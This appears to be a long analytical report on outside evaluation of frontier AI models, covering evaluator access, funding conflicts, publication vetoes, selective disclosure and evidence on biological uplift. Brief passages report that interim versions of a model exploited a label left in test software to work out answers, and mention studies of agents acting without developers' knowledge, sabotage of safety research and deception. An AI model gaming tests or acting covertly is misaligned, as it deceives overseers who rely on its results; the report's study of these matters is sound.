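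Outside testing also takes staff time, because someone has to set up access, supervise it and answer questions. A longer window may delay a release, which is expensive for a company whose competitors are about to release their own models.

Security is a strong reason to restrict white-box access, but it is a poor explanation for a testing window of three working days. Once an evaluator has black-box access to a checkpoint, another two weeks of the same access adds some exposure but reveals no new category of secret. The main drawbacks are staff time and delay. A developer can reasonably object to these, but they are commercial concerns, so a short window is not a sign that the model was too sensitive to test for longer.

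To reduce the security risks, Charnock and colleagues suggest letting evaluators run grey-box tests, and some white-box ones, through an interface that keeps the model on the developer's servers. Developers could also use accounts that expire automatically, logs of everything an evaluator does, and rooms where evaluators read sensitive documents on site. Assigning a staff member to each evaluation would save time, as would using a shared standard such as AEF-1, which the two sides would not have to renegotiate. Charnock and colleagues think these measures make AL2 clearly feasible for developers.

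Apollo Research would go further and give outside evaluators access equivalent to that of the developer's own testers, unless the developer can show they don't need it. It expects that evaluators could do the most sensitive work in protected, isolated environments. More elaborate tools, such as secure enclaves (hardware that lets an evaluator run tests on a model without seeing it), are still too slow and cumbersome for routine use on large models. According to Charnock and colleagues, white-box methods had proved most useful on models whose weights are public, and as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had piloted them on a closed model.

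## Who pays evaluators, who edits their reports and who decides what is published

An evaluator with better access can still depend on the company that grants it. The developer may pay for the tests, supply the computing credits, decide whether to invite the evaluator back and approve the report before publication. Defenders of attestations think a competent organisation can stay honest under these conditions. Sceptics reply that readers can't tell when an evaluator has failed to do so.

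Payment and the hope of future work can bias an evaluator's conclusions without the evaluator noticing, so it may be unable to warn readers. A developer's right to edit the report affects only what readers learn about those conclusions, and the evaluator can tell readers about the edits if its contract allows.

### Money, credits and other ties

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and runs on donations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. It accepts free access to models and free tokens, the units of text that companies charge for. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* names OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among the suppliers. METR also uses the tokens for research and engineering, so that work would become more expensive if a company withdrew them. The METR paper doesn't give the tokens' value, which makes it hard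 to judge how much this tie to the companies matters.

METR has also advised developers on their safety policies, and said in a progress report that it planned to continue (METR, 2025). It may therefore judge a model against a policy it helped to shape. That gives it some stake in the policy looking sensible, even though no payment is involved.

SecureBio, which asks some companies to cover its costs, also promises to disclose conflicts of interest other than funding. Disclosing these is useful because some ties don't appear in an organisation's accounts. For example, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Experience like hers is hard to avoid in such a small field. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*,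 are more concerned about evaluators' staff who still own shares in a former employer or later join a company they assessed.

Commercial evaluators such as Irregular usually need paying customers, and only a few companies build the most capable models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company offers all its outside assessors direct payment, credits or both, and that some decline. It cites Irregular's assessment of GPT-5 as an example of published work but doesn't identify which assessors accepted money, so readers can't tell from it whether OpenAI paid for that assessment.

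OpenAI adds that no payment depends on the results. SecureBio has the same rule, which prevents the crudest kind of influence. But a company can pay for an unfavourable report in full and then hire someone else for the next model. METR, which charges nothing, could lose its access in the same way. By October 2026 it had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times, including two sections of the August 2026 report, and each review depended on Anthropic agreeing to share material.

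### Late disclosure of FrontierMath's funding

A disclosure may also come too late to help the people who needed it. In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, while no earlier model had passed 2%. Epoch AI disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

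Epoch AI's contract initially prevented it from disclosing that OpenAI had funded its FrontierMath benchmark, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, but had agreed orally not to train on them. Epoch AI kept a holdout set to check for such training. Its associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, later said that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

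None of this shows that OpenAI cheated or that the problems were bad. In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%, a result unfavourable to its funder, OpenAI. Epoch noted that OpenAI might have used more computing power and a different selection of problems in its own testing.

Anyone forecasting FrontierMath scores in early December 2024 did not know that one of the companies competing for the top score had commissioned the test and could read it. When an evaluator discloses its funding only in the final report, forecasters face the same problem on a smaller scale, because they have already made their predictions. They would benefit more if the evaluator disclosed its funding when the work began.

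### What OpenAI's contracts let an evaluator publish

OpenAI's post on external testing includes excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. The excerpts are illustrative, so a particular evaluator's contract may differ, and they predate the assessment agreements that OpenAI signed in November 2026.

Under one excerpt, testers may use their work for research and publication if they meet three conditions:

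- the use is not commercial;
- it reveals no confidential information without OpenAI's advance written permission;
- OpenAI has reviewed the text and approved it in writing.

The definition of confidential information covers any model, version or snapshot that OpenAI hasn't released to the general public by the proposed publication date. It also covers everything those models produce and any work the tester created by using them.

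Suppose an evaluator finds that a helpful-only model gives experts substantial help with a dangerous virus. OpenAI then releases the ordinary version, with its refusals. The helpful-only version remains unreleased, so the evaluator still needs OpenAI's permission to publish results on it, however long the ordinary version has been available. The same applies to results from an early checkpoint. The contract therefore puts the tightest restrictions on the findings that come closest to measuring what the model can do.

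Evaluators have more freedom to publish when they test the released product. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a nonprofit's survey of AI companies, OpenAI answered that evaluators may publish without approval if they test the deployed model independently. But the deployed model may refuse most of the dangerous questions, so an evaluator that repeated its earlier tests on it might be unable to reproduce its finding.

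Another excerpt also makes the terms of the agreement confidential. An evaluator bound by the agreement would need OpenAI's permission to explain which clause had stopped it from answering a question. A third excerpt ends most confidentiality duties two years after disclosure, except those covering trade secrets, but many forecasting questions about the model would have closed by then.

SecureBio's own rules don't allow developers to remove results that make a model look bad. The excerpts appear to let OpenAI veto the whole text for any reason. Both can be true if SecureBio negotiated better terms, or if OpenAI doesn't use its veto to hide unfavourable findings. SecureBio published results from a helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so in practice OpenAI allows at least some publication of this kind.

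OpenAI says it reviews evaluators' reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Both aims are reasonable, since an outsider can accidentally reveal a trade secret or misunderstand how a model was set up. But a developer can point out factual errors without being able to block the report, as METR's largest project of 2026 showed.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR examined the risk that AI agents working inside AI companies might act without their developers' knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The editorial arrangements for the exercise could also be used for an assessment of biological uplift.

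METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how METR produced it. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and to a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

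The companies had no right to approve that public report. METR sent them a draft as notice a week before publication, and made minor edits in response to their comments to improve accuracy or add information. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit some evaluation reports for approval. METR still needed OpenAI's approval for its post on GPT-5.6 Sol the following month, so an evaluator's freedom to publish can vary between projects with the same company.

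The report begins with a statement that, except where it explicitly notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. This is much more useful than silence about redactions, but some interesting supporting details were still removed without any note. METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledges was a subjective judgement.

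METR says, with unusual frankness, that its need to stay on good terms with the companies influenced both the design of the project and smaller decisions, such as how readily it objected to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Most careful authors would cut such claims, but METR decided what was defensible and relevant while hoping that the companies would take part again. It says it still stands by its conclusions.

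It also let companies leave without a public announcement at any point before they approved non-public information for the report. If a fifth company had joined and then left after seeing its private report, readers would still have seen a report about four. A company with something embarrassing to hide had the strongest reason to leave, so the companies in the report may look better than the complete group would have.

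### Reviews of Anthropic's unredacted reports

In METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, Anthropic writes the argument that its models pose little risk, and METR reads the unredacted version and publishes a critique. For its first such review, in October 2025, METR also received sample data from earlier tests and an unredacted draft of a review by Anthropic's internal stress-testing team (METR, 2025).

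Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 says Anthropic removes text if it would directly increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree that the public benefit doesn't justify. Anthropic asks its reviewers to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate. METR (2026) assessed them on four criteria, including their scope and whether METR agreed with the public reasons for them. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

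Anthropic revised the report while METR was reviewing it. METR published separate reviews of the versions dated 11 February and 3 March 2026, with an appendix on the differences between its two reviews. It also promised another review if the public version contained changes that affected its opinion. This protects forecasters when the developer publishes a different text from the one the evaluator endorsed, which they would otherwise find hard to detect.

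A review of redactions can miss evidence that the developer never put into the report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that relied on non-public evidence but contained no specific redactions for METR to assess. A reader who looked only for redactions would have thought the section complete. METR did not review whether it was appropriate to leave that evidence out.

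In that case, METR (2026) wrote that it did not think the section adequately supported its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research was very low. Anthropic continued to work with METR and gave it deeper access later that year. METR's criticism of a company it depends on for access is better evidence of independence than a conflict-of-interest policy. It doesn't rule out a milder bias, in which METR publishes its main criticisms but is slower to make the ones it is less sure of.

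Anthropic heavily redacted METR's November 2026 assessment of the company's research speed, and METR used its right to tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on them. In a German repost of the report on uncutnews.ch, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR adds that the public must rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Because METR was willing to say in November that important material was missing, readers have more reason to believe its statement in May that nothing important was.

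### Findings that never reach a system card

Readers of an evaluator's own report can at least look for a redaction statement. If the evaluator publishes nothing, readers depend on the system card, and OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has "the final say for what content goes in System Cards". Both sides agree on or write the excerpts it prints from evaluators' reports. In other cases, OpenAI writes its own summary of the findings and shows it to the evaluator before release, and the evaluator can object if the summary is misleading.

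Selective publication can mislead readers even if every quoted sentence is accurate. Suppose developers commission 100 assessments, and evaluators reach a reassuring judgement in 60 and a worrying one in 40. If developers publish 90% of the reassuring judgements and half of the worrying ones, readers will see 54 reassuring judgements and 20 worrying ones. Only 27% of the published judgements will be worrying, compared with 40% of all the judgements.

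| | Reassuring | Worrying | Share worrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| All judgements | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| Printed in a system card | 54 | 20 | 27% |
| Left out | 6 | 20 | 77% |

These figures are invented, and nobody outside the companies knows the real ones, but they show why a missing judgement can be informative. If a forecaster knows that an evaluator tested the model and reached a verdict that the card omits, she should raise her probability that the verdict was worrying from 40% to 77%. If developers leave out both kinds of verdict equally often, perhaps to save space, she should keep it at 40%. If she doesn't know that the assessment took place, she can't tell that a verdict was left out.

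Some companies have withheld the names of their evaluators. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, said it had commissioned outside testing but preferred not to name the testers. It also ticked a box to say it had committed to reproduce an independent report without redactions. Outsiders cannot check this with the testers because they don't know who they are. In the same survey, xAI said it had commissioned no independent testing before releasing the model in question.

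Developers can also choose wording that hides how close an estimate is to a threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentator's article, compares two versions of a report that Anthropic produced in August 2026. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

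Anthropic's public sentence wasn't false, but it might have led a forecaster to think a doubling was still far off and put too low a probability on Anthropic announcing one in its next report. A statement that a model "does not yet" give novices substantial uplift could mislead forecasters in the same way.

When outsiders reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, a model whose weights it planned to release, OpenAI published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. A system card could do the same for outside judgements by listing each evaluator's conclusion and explaining any disagreement.

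### Evidence from pollution and financial audits

No experiment has measured how much these ties affect AI evaluators. The closest evidence comes from environmental auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor each year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year trial of an alternative with 473 plants.

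The researchers left about half the plants under the existing system. For the others, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors whose readings were accurate earned more.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but 59% exceeded it in the repeat measurements. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they could no longer count on a false report.

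An important similarity between Gujarat's old system and AI evaluation is that the company being tested chooses the tester. But the size of the trial's effect probably doesn't carry over to AI evaluation, because many Gujarati auditors were inventing readings and nothing suggests that SecureBio or METR does that. METR also takes no fee, while the auditors depended on theirs. The trial changed assignment, payment and checking together, so we can't tell from it how much pooled funding would achieve alone.

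Checking an evaluator's work is also much harder for uplift than for chimney emissions. A technician can take a second reading from a chimney and compare both readings with a legal limit. There is no such limit for judging whether a model gives "meaningful expert uplift", and a second evaluator could honestly disagree with the first. Rechecking works best for the parts of an evaluation that produce a number, such as the score on a fixed set of virology questions, provided the developer preserves the model checkpoint.

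Financial auditing is a closer comparison, because accountants also make judgements that honest colleagues might dispute. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found that people's valuations shifted towards the side they represented, even when they gave them privately and had a clear incentive to be accurate. They seem to have believed these biased estimates. If evaluators are similar, neither sincerity nor a rule that payment can't depend on the result will remove the bias.

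Studies of real audits are less consistent. Koivula and Tlaie write that research on financial auditing shows a systematic bias towards outcomes that suit management. They note that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts. But DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, studied companies in financial distress and found no significant link between such fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a client might fail. They suggest that the risk of lawsuits and damage to the auditor's reputation outweighed the value of the fees.

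AI evaluators have reputations to protect, and SecureBio and METR have both published findings that their partners would probably have preferred to avoid. But evaluators face a much weaker threat of lawsuits than accounting firms do. Investors who lose money can sue a firm that approved false accounts, but it is unclear who could sue an evaluator for underestimating uplift. An evaluator's mistake is also less likely to be discovered than an accountant's, because a model's contribution to an attack may never become public, as a bankruptcy does. The financial evidence therefore supports moderate suspicion of AI evaluators, strongest when the judgement is close and nobody else can check it.

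### Pooled funding and assignment

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would choose the evaluators and pay them. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated in 2025 that a company spending $19 billion to $100 billion would contribute $10 million to $50 million a year, which is comparable to what large American companies pay for financial audits.

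Under Koivula and Tlaie's proposal, the Frontier Model Forum would provide the first money for a fund to pay evaluators. Competitors that pool their resources can raise antitrust concerns, so an independent nonprofit would administer the fund, with advice from both industry and civil society. That would also make the fund somewhat more independent of the Forum's members, whose models the evaluators would test. Evaluators would have to meet published standards, and they would have a protected way to report interference. They would also rotate away from a company after a set period.

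Under a fund like this, the developer would no longer choose or directly pay the evaluator, so evaluators would have less reason to worry about being invited back. But the developer would still control access to the model and, unless the fund's rules forbade it, could still insist on approving the report. A developer that disliked its assigned evaluator could offer a weak checkpoint and only three days to test it. The fund would therefore need minimum terms for access and publication, and a way to respond when a developer refused them, such as announcing the refusal.

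Governments and philanthropists could pay for evaluations without money from the companies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, recommends that they fund continuing evaluation outside the companies. The report lists RAND among the organisations that already do some of this work, so RAND might receive part of the money. It also argues that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. A forecasting platform that took money from OpenAI while resolving questions about OpenAI's models would have much the same conflict of interest as an evaluator paid by OpenAI.

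An easier reform would be for evaluators to announce each assessment when it starts, stating its funding, its subject and the intended date of the report. Readers would then know if a company had withdrawn or a report had failed to appear. Developers might object that this would reveal the existence of an unreleased model. To address that, the evaluator could give the notice to a third party, which would publish it on the day the model is released.

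A third party that assigns evaluators also needs several qualified ones to choose from. A fund could rotate evaluators of general cyber ability fairly easily, because several organisations do that work. In virology, few outside groups have both the laboratory experience and the private tests, so a random draw might select SecureBio almost every time. Rotation would then replace the most experienced evaluator with a less experienced one, and the loss of skill could outweigh the gain in independence. In such a field, the fund could let the specialist do the main assessment and pay another group to repeat a random sample of its tests.

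## From test results to a claim of uplift

An evaluator with good access, no funding from the developer and control over its own report may still not have measured what a forecasting question is about. Most outside tests in biology measure what a model can do, not how much better a person does with its help.

NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, a work plan for a group of evaluators from China, Europe and the United States, distinguishes three kinds of study. Capability evaluations estimate what a model can do. Safeguard evaluations test how well particular controls block harmful help. Uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who don't. According to NTI, none of them directly measures biological risk. To infer a change in risk, an evaluator also needs an account of who the attacker is and evidence that the model removes an obstacle that attacker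 faces.

Researchers use "uplift" in more than one sense. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), a paper on AI assistants for biologists, defines it as a change in benchmark scores between two forms of access, and explicitly not as a measure of what people can do. A question that resolves YES on "a published finding of uplift" could therefore resolve YES because of a study with no human participants.

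### Five kinds of evidence

Cheap, quick tests of biological uplift tend to be far removed from an attack, while experiments that come closer to one tend to be slower and more expensive.

| Kind of evidence | What happens | What a strong result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | the model answers a fixed set of questions | the model knows things that few people know | whether a user could get that knowledge out of the model and act on it |
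| Agent task | the model carries out several steps on a computer, using software tools | the model can do those steps itself | whether the user could do the rest, especially the physical work |
| Expert conversation | a specialist questions the model at length | the advice impresses someone able to judge it | how well the specialist, or a novice, would have done without it |
| Written trial | people answer questions or write a plan, some with the model and some without | the model improves people's written work | whether the plan would work in a laboratory |
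| Laboratory trial | people do physical experiments, some with the model and some without | the model improves people's practical results | whether the result holds for other people, newer models and real weapons |

On SecureBio's virology test, language models alone scored much higher than novices using language models. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that three dozen leading experts, each taking part of the test, averaged 22%. Biology novices who could consult language models scored 28%, while the latest models on their own scored between 55% and 61%. If the novices could have passed on a model's answers, they would have scored about as well as the model. Some of the gap may exist because the novices used older models, but a forecaster who used a model's score to estimate how a novice would do with its help would still greatly overestimate the novice's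 score.

Novices can still gain a lot on written and computer-based work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes a study of eight sets of such tasks in which novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. The ratio alone doesn't show how often the novices were right.

SecureBio uses agent tasks because a knowledge test covers only a single question and answer. Cai (2025), in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, explains that the organisation designs each test to measure one ability and combines tests to cover a route to an attack. It has also checked some model-written protocols by carrying them out in a laboratory. An agent result can reveal more about a novice's prospects than a knowledge score, because the user's skill hardly matters for a step that the agent completes alone. But this applies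 only to steps on a computer. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026), which describes a SecureBio test of how well models use protein-design software, leaves the measurement of uplift to future studies that would compare how novices, trained researchers and specialists perform with and without a model.

The most alarming accounts come from experts' conversations with chatbots. In SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), the Stanford microbiologist David Relman says of one chatbot he tested, "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it." Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the chatbots' answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. The conversations cannot settle this disagreement because Relman can judge whether the advice was good, but not how far a novice would have got with a search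 engine. The companies' point about public information is fair, but such information can still be hard for a beginner to find, select and combine. SecureBio's judgement that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful uplift also came from its scientists' manual assessment.

A written trial has a comparison group, which conversations lack, but that group is not always the right one. In November 2026 the AI developer Reflection published the *Beam Model Technical Report*, which includes a trial with 20 participants. Ten had access to a pre-launch version of Reflection's Beam model and ten to Kimi K3, a rival model. Each had to write a plan for reconstructing a virus, and graders looked for 14 features that a workable plan should contain. The participants did no laboratory work, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

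Reflection wanted to know whether releasing Beam would add to the risk from models already available, and comparing it with Kimi K3 is a sensible way to find out. But the company also concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The trial can't support that conclusion, because no group worked without a model. If both models had helped their users a lot, the two groups could still have had similar results. A question that accepted "a human trial that finds no material uplift" would probably still resolve YES based on Reflection's statement.

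No study covers the whole path from an idea to an attack. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, says in its *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that the end-to-end risk is very hard to test, so researchers rely on "snapshots" of parts of it. Her team's own study found that removing the safeguards from models with public weights was trivial and cheap. For such models, an evaluator's favourable verdict on safeguards would be weak evidence about how much help a determined attacker could get.

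### How OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's decision to treat Astra as High in biology and chemistry rests largely on the lowest kind of evidence on the ladder. OpenAI assumes that a novice's main obstacle is learning laboratory work, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge (know-how gained from practice). It tested Astra on four sets of written questions on these subjects and compared each score with an indicative threshold based on experts' answers.

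| Test | Experts in the comparison | Indicative threshold | Astra's original score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 36 virologists | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA, on common published procedures (108 questions) | 19 scientists with PhDs | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting (60 questions) | experts' most common answer to each question | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
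| TroubleshootingBench, on unpublished procedures (156 questions) | 12 scientists with PhDs | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

On three of the tests, the threshold is roughly the score that only the top fifth of experts exceeded. Astra therefore outscored most of the virologists who took the test on troubleshooting virology experiments. But OpenAI defines High by how much a model helps novices, and none of these comparisons included novices.

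Astra passed two of the four thresholds on its original scores, and three when OpenAI counted refusals as successes. The difference comes from the tacit-knowledge test, where the two scores imply that Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused 16. A model that declines to answer may still know the answer, so OpenAI counts refusals as successes and describes the result as a conservative upper bound. SecureBio's method, which leaves out refused questions, would give Astra 38 out of 44, or 86%, which also exceeds the 80% threshold. To reach 80% on all 60 questions, Astra would have needed to know the answers to 10 of the 16 it refused. OpenAI's count is therefore reasonable here, although Astra may have refused the hardest questions.

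The upper bound is a cautious basis for a safety decision but a poor measure of progress. OpenAI says that some scores rose sharply mainly because safety training made Astra refuse more often, not because the model knew more biology. A developer could raise such a score by training its next model to refuse everything. A forecaster predicting whether a model will pass a refusal-adjusted threshold is therefore partly predicting how cautious the developer will make the model.

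For the Critical threshold, OpenAI used four tests of biological design and prediction, and Astra did not reach the indicative level on any of them. For instance, it scored 0.40 on a test about how small changes affect a human protein, where the threshold was 0.60. OpenAI also ran a helpful-only version, which makes refusals a less likely explanation for the low scores. The thresholds are less certain, because OpenAI says they were difficult to set and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

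A low test score does not always mean low ability. On a test that OpenAI is retiring, Astra scored 0% at predicting which designed proteins would bind to a target, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. Such a large drop in biological ability is hard to believe. OpenAI also found that some interim versions had used a label left in the test software to work out how many correct answers each problem had.

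SecureBio's outside testing of Astra also consisted mostly of knowledge tests and agent tasks. OpenAI reported that Astra's score on SecureBio's virology test was the highest SecureBio had seen. On World Class Bio, the test of specialists' knowledge, Astra scored 61.6%, below GPT-5.6 Sol's 67.6%, and on the human pathogen test the two models scored almost the same. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding biological AI models from published papers. Its helpful-only version reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same six tasks.

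None of these results compares people with and without Astra. Even if the card had included an overall verdict from SecureBio that the model gives novices uplift, that verdict, however well founded, would have been an expert inference from the model's abilities.

### The laboratory trial of February 2026

The strongest public evidence on novices comes from a trial at Active Site, a nonprofit. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and language models. The participants, mostly undergraduates, had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. They worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff judging the results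 did not know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, and one more success among those with models would have made the counts equal.

Other results favoured the models. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among those who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. The group with models also got further in 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval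 ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be a modest hindrance or a more than twofold improvement. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they registered in advance.

The trial was too small for such difficult tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. In a companion study, experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. All four figures were much too high. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

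A forecaster can use those figures to decide how much the result should change her estimate. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the models had no effect or that they doubled the odds. A trial like this would give a non-significant result about 95% of the time if the models had no effect, and 64% of the time if they doubled the odds. A non-significant result alone should therefore raise her probability of no effect only from 50% to about 60%. If she had instead considered no effect and a tripling of the odds equally likely, it should rise to about 78%. The trial is better evidence against very large uplift from mid-2025 models than against uplift in general.

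The result is weaker still as evidence about later models. Participants mainly used models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that were available in June 2025, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 added near the end. The models' safety filters were off, so blocked answers don't explain the result. But many participants may not have used the models as effectively as they could have, since 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

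*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, draws on the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. In one task, participants had to choose pieces of DNA from a list and then join them together. The original analysis counted 56 people in the group with models as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them finished the task, which suggested that most had failed at the bench. But many had requested several pieces, including wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate at the bench could therefore have been 41% (12 out of 29) rather than 21% (12 out of 56).

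The distinction matters because a better model can correct bad advice more easily than it can give someone manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and they expect that future trials could show more uplift. This is plausible, but better answers to old questions are evidence only about the models. It would take another laboratory trial to show that participants would act on the better advice and succeed.

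Researchers also disagree about how much a novice's inexperience protects the public. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock, Mak and other SecureBio scientists (2026), argues that biosecurity specialists rely too much on this protection. Results from Active Site's control group partly support that view, because more than half the group succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it requires hands-on skill. But 71 of the group's 76 members failed to complete the core tasks, even with an equipped laboratory and materials supplied, both of which a real attacker would have to find.

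Two of the trial's outside funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, had a representative on its advisory board, which authorised publication. The Forum's members include the companies whose models were tested. Hong and colleagues say that funders gave advice but had no authority over the design. They also registered their main outcome before the trial began, which limited anyone's scope to choose a convenient result afterwards.

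Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. The UK has also set up an AI Biosecurity Lab. *Silicon meets DNA*, in the Hindustan Times, says the lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. One of the lab's aims is to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon, so it could eventually produce the missing evidence, though AI developers would partly fund that work.

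### Precautionary designations and Anthropic's CB thresholds

Developers release new models faster than anyone can run an eight-week trial, so they often decide on safeguards without knowing whether a model gives uplift. A precautionary designation is reasonable, since unnecessary safeguards do much less harm than a successful attack. When Anthropic activated stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, its evidence came from written trials, expert testing and virology questions, and it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. OpenAI and Google took precautions for similar reasons that year.

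In 2026 Anthropic's system cards refer to two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns weapons that already exist, and CB-2 concerns novel ones. The cards do not word their findings alike:

- For Claude Opus 4.8, in May, Anthropic based its overall conclusion on the model not advancing beyond its most capable one.
- For Claude Mythos 5, in June, Anthropic said that the model did not cross CB-2, but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. It thought that the version without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".
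- For Claude Opus 5, in July, Anthropic said it treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, but not CB-2.
- For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic considered the uplift to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons to be "limited", and noted its uncertainty.

The statement on Mythos 5 would resolve "Will Anthropic say that a model has crossed CB-2?" as NO, but "Will Anthropic say that a model can significantly uplift threat actors?" as YES. The phrase "treats as having" in the Opus 5 finding may reflect precaution, as it may in OpenAI's classification of Astra.

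The CB-2 threshold also changed during the year. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes since the previous report. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from a site that tracks companies' policies, the earlier text was about helping moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new text requires a model to be able to functionally replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that considerably sped up such a team's work without replacing its specialists might have met the old description and would not meet the new one. Forecasters who predicted a CB-2 finding under the earlier wording may therefore have been predicting a different event.

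Outsiders have difficulty checking a CB-2 finding because much of the evidence comes from human judgement. MCNAIR, which reviewed the evidence on the later Claude Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic depended on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The newest automated CB-2 test it could identify dated from the Opus 4.8 card in May. MCNAIR could examine only what Anthropic had published, so its review checks the reasoning but does not retest the model.

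Outside testing of Anthropic's models has been more visible in other areas. UK AISI's findings on Claude Opus 4.6 concerned sabotage of safety research, and Apollo Research looked for deception. The summary of the Mythos 5 card names no outside tester in its passage on chemical and biological weapons, though it cites METR's testing for another conclusion.

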